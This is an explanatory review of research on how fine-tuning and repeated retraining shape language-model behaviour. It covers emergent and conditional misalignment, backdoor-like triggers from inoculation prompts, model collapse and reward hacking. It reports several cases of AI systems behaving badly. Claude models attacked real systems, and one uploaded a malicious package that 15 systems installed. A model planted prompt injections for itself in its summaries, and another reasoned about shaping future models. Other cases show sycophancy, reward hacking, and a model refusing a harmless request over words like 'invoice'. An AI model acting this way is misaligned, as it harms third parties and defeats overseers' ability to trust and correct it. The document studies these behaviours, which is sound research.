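The team fine-tuned several models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They asked each model 822 real user questions that could have harmful answers, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for harmfulness. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less harmful the further a question was from the training prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ordering. Before fine-tuning, it was about −0.07.

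This result probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of questions with similar distances and reported the network layer where the relation was strongest. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation, which is still useful to a developer choosing what to test.

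The format of the training data matters as well as its subject. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to someone asking for help. Although the content was the same, training on the code versions caused less misalignment on ordinary questions, with an average difference of 52.5%.

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model takes on an evil persona. If it did so on every prompt, distance shouldn't matter. To check this, the team took models without the fine-tuning and told them to be evil. These models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones, but the harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance. This is good evidence against a persona that takes over completely, though the fine-tuned models could still have one that some prompts bring out more than others.

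Paraphrasing a question or adding a few random tokens to the end could greatly change how harmful the answers were, but distance hardly predicted the change. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but a developer must train the model and grade its answers before fitting it. All of these experiments used SFT on text from outside the model, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for on-policy training.

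The same approach works to some extent for good behaviour. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models to follow one value at a time, chosen from 49 in Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values. They tried to predict these changes in advance using two measures of similarity between values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the changes, while similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values in examples reached 0.45. Values with similar descriptions may therefore have quite different representations inside the model.

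### Models that misbehave only in familiar contexts

A test made of ordinary questions can miss bad behaviour that is concentrated near the training data. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed this by training GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave one 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

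In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chats. Adding the chats hid the misalignment more than it removed it. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% with that mix and 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

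A large model can fit both parts of such a mixture by learning when each applies, just as the line with a squared term could fit both inputs whatever their weights. Training on the chats teaches the model how to answer chats but has little effect on what it does when the prompt looks like code. It worked better to train on 10,000 good chats *after* the insecure code, but the rate of misaligned answers under the Python prompt was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

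Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. However, the instruction can become a trigger for the behaviour. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, written in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role-play almost eliminated this, but when the same instruction appeared in a test, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in some models.

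On-policy data reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt and either its own wrong answers or another model's. When tested with the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on the other model's. With related prompts, only the model trained on the other's text misbehaved. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including the written reasoning that led to each answer also helped DeepSeek.

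Ordinary training data can create similar triggers by accident. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble training data from separate collections, each with its own subject, format and style. A model may learn to associate a behaviour with the style of the prompts instead of the situation that calls for it. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

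Murray and colleagues found such failures with an automated search that combines features of prompts and concentrates on combinations that produce bad answers. The failures usually persisted when the prompts were reworded, so they didn't depend on a single phrase. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, the team traced many of them to particular patterns in that data. Because the search looks for failures, its results don't show how often users encounter them.

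### Choosing tests for rare contexts

A random sample of real prompts isn't enough to find a conditional failure. Suppose 1% of prompts contain a trigger and the model answers 5% of those badly. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of producing no bad answers. If developers know which data caused concern, they can write test prompts that imitate its subject and format, and use activation distance to find others that the model represents similarly. If they don't know, they need a broader search like the one by Murray and colleagues.

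Published tests also lose value over time. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the 2025 blackmail scenario with four newer models, and none resorted to blackmail. The newer models may be safer in general, or their developers may only have trained them on similar scenarios.

Incidents that Anthropic began to disclose in July 2026 show how much tests can leave out. Several Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

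Anthropic then built a simulated version of that situation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The company found no single cause in the training data, but adding more alignment environments to RL reduced one of the underlying faults, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue its task. The improvement showed up on a test that the company had kept out of training.

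## What repeated retraining converges to

Most of the experiments so far stopped after a few rounds of training, but developers keep retraining for years, often on data that their earlier models helped create. Several simple theories describe where this leads.

### Data that respond to the model

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative* because they change the outcome they predict. In place of one fixed distribution of data, they use a map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which is the distribution that results when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. In *repeated retraining*, the developer puts a model into use, collects data, and fits the next model to them:

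$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces.

Suppose the data have mean $1+a\theta$ and the model predicts a single number, $\theta$, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction is the mean, so retraining gives $\theta_{t+1}=1+a\theta_t$. Starting from 0:

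| $a$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | Grows without limit |
| −1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.49 | Swings ever more widely |

The only stable point is $1/(1-a)$, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by $a$. With $a=0.5$, the distance halves each round, so retraining converges to the stable point. With $a=1.2$, the stable point is −5, and retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

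Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit, $\gamma$ the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ a limit on how fast the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

For squared error, $\beta=\gamma$, so the condition here is that $a$ lies between −1 and 1. If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining never converges on some problems. A neural network's loss doesn't have a minimum curvature of this kind, so the theorem is a useful guide for language models but doesn't guarantee that retraining them converges.

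*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. With $a=-1.2$ and all rounds pooled equally, the predictions go 1, 0.4, 0.44, 0.448, approaching the stable point at 0.45. DAgger's pooled data steady the kart's steering in the same way. With $a=1.2$, the predictions still diverge under pooling, but more slowly.

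*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any no-regret method converges to a stable result, however the data change in response to the model. That result may be a random mixture of models. No single steering setting is stable for the kart, but choosing with equal probability between a setting just left of the middle and one just right of it is very nearly stable.

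### Stable models that perform badly

In the example with the mean, the stable model is also optimal. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose a feature $x$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta x$, and the true probability of heads is $0.5+0.2x+0.2\theta x$, so the true probability partly follows the prediction.

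| | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads at $x=1$ | True chance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model predicts a stronger bias than the coin has, which makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" only means the lowest loss, and a developer may well prefer the stable model's accurate prediction of 75%.

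*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In one version, the loss is $\theta^2/2-\theta z$ and the data are always $z=0.75\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model in use. The best fit to the last round's data is $\theta=z$, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, shrinking it towards zero. But substituting $z=0.75\,\theta$ into the loss gives $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at zero. Each new model therefore does worse in use than the last, even though it is the best fit to the data the developer had.

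Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber. A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that a developer who looks only at data collected at a stable point will see no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists. To find the better model, the developer has to anticipate how the data will respond, or try models that look worse on the current data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss isn't very sensitive to the data, but Miller and colleagues point out that the bound on this distance is often too loose to be useful.

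*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for models that strongly influence their data, provided outcomes depend at least slightly on something the model can't change. If clicks on a video depend 90% on the platform's prediction and 10% on the video's quality, each round of retraining removes 10% of the remaining error. After 22 rounds, about 90% of the initial error is gone and the predictions mostly reflect quality.

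If the influence is stronger still, as with $a=1.2$, a penalty on large predictions restores convergence. Adding $0.5\,\theta^2$ to the loss changes the update to $\theta_{t+1}=(1+1.2\,\theta_t)/1.5$, which settles at 3.33. This differs from both the underlying signal, 1, and the stable point of the original problem, −5. Hardt claims only that retraining recovers the *direction* of the signal, so the model ranks videos correctly but its predictions are the wrong size. Even the ranking can be wrong if the model influences some videos more than others.

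### Policies that change their environment

In ordinary RL, a policy affects which states it visits, but the environment's rules stay fixed. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the rewards and the transitions between states depend on the policy too. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) gives the example of chatbot users who adapt to the chatbot's policy.

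A one-state, two-action example from Mandal and colleagues fits the yamllint agent. Suppose the agent can either ask the user for a missing configuration file or attempt the fix immediately. The more often it asks, the more users learn to attach the file in advance, so asking becomes less useful and fixing immediately works better. Let $\theta$ be the share of the time the agent asks, and let the rewards be $0.5-0.2\,\theta$ for asking and $0.5+0.2\,\theta$ for an immediate fix.

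An agent that asks a quarter of the time earns 0.45 when it asks and 0.55 when it doesn't. Its average of 0.525 is the highest possible. But immediate fixes earn more in its data, so retraining teaches it to stop asking. Users then stop attaching the file, and the average falls to 0.5. Never asking is the only stable policy, because the data show no advantage in asking.

Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if it includes a strong enough penalty that favours spreading visits evenly over states and actions, but the required strength is implausible in practice. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.99, fixed transitions and rewards that respond only slightly to the policy ($\varepsilon_r=0.01$), the penalty's coefficient has to exceed 750 million, which would swamp any ordinary reward. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) settles for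 a stable mixture of policies, which lets it avoid assumptions about how smoothly the environment responds. Stability still doesn't guarantee good performance, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for all aiming at stable policies that may be suboptimal.

### Models trained on their own samples

A generative model can influence its later data directly, by writing them. Suppose the model is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each round draws $n$ samples from it and fits a new curve with the sample mean $\bar x$ and the variance $s^2=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$. Since

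$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2=\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

and the two terms on the right have expected values $n\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma^2$$

The fitted mean is the average of the samples, so the samples lie closer to it than to the true mean, and the new curve is slightly too narrow. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original.

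Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but falls outweigh rises of the same percentage. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves only 75%. After 100 rounds, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

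Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of degradation *model collapse*. In *early* collapse, the model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. A word that doesn't appear in one round's sample has probability zero in the next model, so it never comes back. In *late* collapse, the model's output has little variety and hardly resembles the original distribution.

Collapse can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that a bell curve fitted to $n$ samples per round takes on the order of $n$ rounds to collapse, or roughly a million rounds with a million samples. In a model that only tracks word frequencies, a word that occurred $m$ times in the original text survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1-e^{-m/k}$. A word with 100 occurrences has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that occurred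 once has only about a 2% chance.

Language models can deteriorate much faster than this. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, where lower is better. When later generations trained on none of the original data, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly, although these runs also made twice as many passes over the data.

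The team generated the text with beam search, which probably caused part of the damage. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one at random, so it cuts off rare text in every generation.

### Replacing old data or adding to them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each round throws away the previous data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used each model to generate an equally large set of new stories, then trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Error on test stories from the original dataset rose with every generation when new data replaced old, but stayed the same or fell when data accumulated. Since the original stories were also machine-written,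 the benefit came from keeping a fixed original dataset and did not depend on humans having written it.

Accumulated datasets are also larger, so the team trained on entirely synthetic datasets of the same size. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. Replacement did more damage when sampling was less random, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

For linear regression, the effect of repeated retraining can be calculated exactly. Let $c$ be the error of a model trained once on the original data. Each round of synthetic data adds new noise to the labels.

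| Training data in round $n$ | Error | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch | $c\,n$ | $100\,c$ |
| Synthetic data from the latest model, $n$ times as many | Roughly $c\,(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n)$ | About $5.2\,c$ |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | $c\,(1+\frac14+\dots+\frac1{n^2})$ | $1.63\,c$ |

With accumulation, the batch from round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, even though the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

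This result is reassuring about collapse, but 99 rounds of synthetic data still raised the error by 63%, so a developer would have done better to stop after the first round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that accumulating synthetic data gives worse final models than training on real data alone. Accumulation worked less well for an image model trained on faces. The model's error kept rising slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

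### The share of fresh data

New real data can correct a model as well as slow its decline. Let $P_t$ be a language model's probabilities for the next token, $P^*$ the true ones, and $\lambda$ the synthetic share of each round's data. With unlimited data and perfect training, Hardt shows that

$$P_{t+1}-P^*=\lambda\,(P_t-P^*)$$

With 10% fresh data per round, the error halves in about seven rounds. The fresh share can shrink over time and the error will still go to zero, as long as the shares sum to infinity over all rounds. A share of $1/t$ in round $t$ is enough, but $1/t^2$ isn't. With no fresh data but unlimited samples, the model doesn't change, so the narrowing of the bell curve comes entirely from drawing a limited number of samples.

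Keeping all the data is a disadvantage here. If each round adds 10% real and 90% synthetic data to a growing pool, the error after $t$ rounds shrinks only as $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Old data average out sampling noise, which is why keeping them helped in the work of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but they also preserve the mistakes of early models. Keeping all the data makes most sense when the original dataset is good.

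A fixed share of fresh data also limits the damage from sampling noise. If 10% of the 100 samples in each round come from the original bell curve, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original instead of falling to zero. For some tasks, a fixed share may not be enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) finds that a fixed share of real labels keeps the true signal in the data, but that noise can still cause failure if the sample doesn't grow.

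The same reasoning extends to models that train on each other's outputs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model collapses if data can reach it, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source. A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model generating that data has stable sources.

### Why the results disagree

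The results that show collapse mostly assume that each round discards the old data, adds nothing from outside, and draws a fixed number of samples. The results that show collapse can be avoided relax at least one of these assumptions but depend on other conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the fraction of real data approaches zero, if the number of samples grows slowly with the number of rounds. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which a method that works on real data collapses arbitrarily quickly on accumulated synthetic data.

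Researchers also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a bounded average error as avoiding collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by a single run, because developers can't afford to train many sequences of large models and average the results. By that standard, the bell curve with a constant expected variance collapses.

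By the strictest definition, a model has collapsed when more data no longer improve it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can cause this. As a simple illustration, if 0.1% of the data come from a source whose average is off by 1, the fitted average is off by 0.001 however much data the developer collects. Dohmatob's result is compatible with Hardt's because Hardt's synthetic data come from a model that improves each round, so the error in those data shrinks too. A tiny permanent error matters much less to most users than a model that gets worse with every generation.

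### Filters and verifiers

A developer who can't collect more real data can try to remove the synthetic part. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is real, and a filter wrongly rejects a share $e_1$ of the real data and wrongly accepts a share $e_2$ of the synthetic data, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives the real share afterwards as

$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha(1-e_1)}{\alpha(1-e_1)+(1-\alpha)e_2}$$

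If 10% of the data is real, a filter that wrongly discards 10% of the real text and wrongly keeps 10% of the synthetic text raises the real share to 50%. If the synthetic text becomes convincing enough that half of it gets through, the real share rises only to 17%.

*Verification* checks whether an output is good rather than where it came from. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data did substantially better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. The verifier can supply information that the model's own samples lack, so it can replace fresh data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) objects that such methods assume a verifier that can recognise good data across the whole task, which is unrealistic when each organisation sees only part of the data.

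Small errors in the verifier can also build up. In the yamllint example from the discussion of reward models, 30% of the patches fix the bug, 69% leave it in place and 1% switch off the warnings. Suppose the tests accept 95% of the real fixes, 10% of the useless patches and every patch that switches off the warnings, and that each new agent exactly reproduces the mixture of accepted patches. If the developer stops after three rounds, 96% of the agent's patches are real fixes and about 4% switch off the warnings. But each round makes switching off the warnings about 5% more common relative to real fixes, and by round 67 the agent does it more often than it fixes the bug.

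## How a model's outputs reach its later training data

A much less serious habit seems to have spread from one OpenAI model to the next, as switching off the warnings did in the patch example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and did so more often as new versions came out.

### The goblin habit

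After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little alarm until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. Staff then noticed that the words were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt told the model to be a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

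The system prompt explained only part of this. When staff compared RL outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same tasks, the reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so the team tracked the habit during training both with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The absolute increases could still be very different, since both rates would double if mentions went from 4% to 8% of Nerdy answers and from 0.05% to 0.1% of other answers. Even so, the measurement is good evidence that training under one prompt changed the model's behaviour under others.

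The team also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI proposes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the habit more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts become SFT data, and the next model learns the habit from them. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The loop is plausible, but how much of the increase it caused is unknown. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, so its own RL may have used the faulty reward too. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed to train a second copy without the creature examples, and it doesn't report doing this.

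Reusing outputs also preserves a habit from one model to the next, while rewarding them makes it more common. Suppose 0.1% of answers mention goblins before RL, and each model's RL multiplies that rate by 1.5. If people write the SFT data for every new model, each one ends up at 0.15%. If the previous model writes the data, the rate reaches 0.76% after five models. Without the reward, reuse would leave the rate at about 0.1%.

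OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, which reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5. For that model, developers added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In a later experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) examined why some habits spread from one prompt to others. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under each of 15 system prompts. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour learned under some other prompts stayed confined to those prompts. The further a prompt's activations were, before training, from those of the default prompt, the less the behaviour learned under it spread.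 The correlation was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger one.

Earlier training could make a new behaviour spread more to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues first used ordinary web text to teach a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would under its default one, and then trained a new behaviour. For goblins, the gap between the rate under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points. For *sycophancy*, agreeing with users even when they are wrong, the gap fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points.

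The team also tested a KL penalty that keeps a chosen persona close to its earlier behaviour. In RL, the penalty cut *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the intended task) from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model still became more accurate. The goblin experiments used SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about what happened in OpenAI's RL.

### A summariser that reads its own summaries

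A model's outputs can also become its inputs within a single task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level it also read its summaries of earlier parts.

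To collect training data for the higher levels, the team used summaries written by an existing model as inputs. After training, the new model wrote its own summaries, which differed from the ones it had been trained on. Each round of training therefore left the model with unfamiliar inputs at every level except the lowest, where it read the book itself. The mismatch was worst near the top level and late in the book, where the model had written more of the input text.

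Mistakes in one summary could also carry over into the summaries written from it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for someone's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Labellers judged each summary only against its direct input, so a higher-level summary that faithfully repeated this mistake could still get a good score.

Wu and colleagues didn't measure how severe the shift was. More training on the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, so the improvement in the inputs seems to have mattered more than their unfamiliarity. The team therefore trained on the first sections of a book until those summaries looked reasonable, then added the summary that combined them, and only later trained on all levels.

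Training on every level in the last stage didn't clearly help. Models trained only on the first group of sections and their combined summary did about as well on whole books, and the final 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that labellers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were incoherent, which made the training signal noisier. Another is that only about a third of the RL tasks came from the lowest level, although most tasks come from that level when the model is used. This second explanation is unlikely, because the final model was worse at every level. The team also couldn't rule out a bug.

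The states also differed between the stages. In the earlier stage, the policy wrote all the summaries it had to combine during RL. In the last stage, it wrote the summaries one level below, but an older model had written the summaries beneath those. Wu and colleagues suggest generating all the summaries with the current policy, but that would mean training on fewer books with the same compute.

They also saw an earlier pattern similar to the goblins. When they started an RL run from the previous RL model, the policy came to favour summaries that began with a character's name and "reflects". They went back to starting from the latest supervised model, which also worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with reward models.

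The same problem now arises when coding agents summarise a long task so that they can continue it later. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes 27 cases in training where an unreleased OpenAI model wrote summaries that in effect contained *prompt injections* (text that works as unauthorised instructions) for itself to read later.

### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

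Wu and colleagues call the problem *auto-induced distributional shift*, a term from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). It means a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a change can be good, as when an effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

A model's influence on its later training data becomes a problem when the model improves its score by changing its inputs in a way the developer didn't intend. A news recommender meant to predict clicks can improve its score by learning to predict them better, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Retraining can converge to a stable point even when the model has no incentive to change its inputs, so Krueger and colleagues designed two small tests to find when a model exploits its influence.

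In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying on the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the first number and eliminates the later error on the second. A learner passes if it still predicts zero.

The second is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

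| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. The developer wants a learner that considers only the current reward, and therefore defects, because such a learner has no reason to change its future inputs.

Ordinary training algorithms almost always passed both tests. Learners often failed when the team added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but selection favoured learners that had set up good conditions for themselves.

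Population-based training caused failures even when selection happened after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a better score when selection happens. The same correlation sometimes caused failures in *Q-learning* too, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. Because the learner usually repeats its last move, it mostly receives 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. In three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though there was no selection between learners.

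Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that each investment benefits a learner other than the one that made it. This brought failures close to normal levels in both tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed the users and their interests faster.

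The learners in these tests were tiny, and the environments clearly rewarded changing the inputs. But companies also select between models over periods longer than a single training run. If a developer releases several versions and builds on the one its users rate highest, that choice can favour a version that has changed its users' expectations, even if no training run rewarded this.

A capable language model might also reason directly about its influence. OpenAI reports in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* that, during RL, a model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models.

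### Training a model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* uses a model's outputs to produce its next training signal. It teaches the model to give similar answers across different samples or versions of a prompt, and it requires little or no human labelling. Africa and Mani tested how this affects a model that already behaves badly in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (June 2026).

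They made 108 misaligned models by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each to show one of four faults. For sycophancy, they trained a model on about 20 examples of confirming users' correct arithmetic answers, and it then often confirmed wrong answers too. The other faults were reward hacking, emergent misalignment, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

Five of the seven consistency methods had the misaligned model label new prompts with its own answers, then trained it on those labels. One of these sampled three answers and kept the one the model gave the highest average log-probability. Another had the model revise a draft. The remaining two trained the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its answers or its activations.

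The table also includes *greedy self-training*, a control in which the model writes one answer by always choosing the most probable token and then trains on it, with no selection or revision. Changes are in percentage points.

| Fault | Runs that reduced it, all seven methods | Average change, five labelling methods | Average change, greedy self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −7.1 |
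| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Misleading pattern | 50% | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | −0.7 |

The two methods that used misleading cues had larger effects, lowering reward hacking by about 50 points but raising sycophancy by 10 to 19. However, models trained with them scored only 26–28% on MMLU, compared with about 52% for the other methods. MMLU questions have four options, so these scores are barely better than chance, and some of the models may have stopped cheating because they had lost much of their general ability.

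Africa and Mani expected the effect to come from selection. As in best-of-n sampling, keeping the highest-scoring answer changes the rate of bad behaviour only if the score is related to that behaviour. When they sorted answers by score, the rate of bad behaviour usually varied by less than 10 percentage points from the lowest-scoring tenth to the highest, so selection could change that rate only slightly.

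They then varied how many answers they chose from for an 8-billion-parameter Llama that hacked rewards. The method in which the model scores its own answers reduced reward hacking by 22% without any selection, but gave no reduction when they chose the best of eight answers. The other two methods they tested also did about as well or better without selection.

The source of the labels mattered more. When the team replaced half the labels with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama that hadn't learned to hack rewards, the reduction grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. With answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The results are noisy, since 19.5% and 24.9% come from the same set-up, but that difference is too small to explain the opposite trends.

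The team concludes that the main cause is the difference between the labels and the model's usual outputs. In the control, training on unselected answers also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, which supports the conclusion for those two problems. Always choosing the most probable token might remove a fault that takes many forms. Suppose a model cheats in 60% of its answers, split equally among three tricks, and gives the same honest answer in the other 40%. The honest answer is the most probable single answer, so it becomes the label.

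Labelling alone doesn't explain the rise in sycophancy, because greedy self-training didn't cause one. Something in the selection or revision of answers seems to add it. The greedy control also sampled answers differently, but the revision method started from the same kind of greedy answer and still raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists under such methods because it nearly always takes the same form, praise followed by agreement, but they acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal account.

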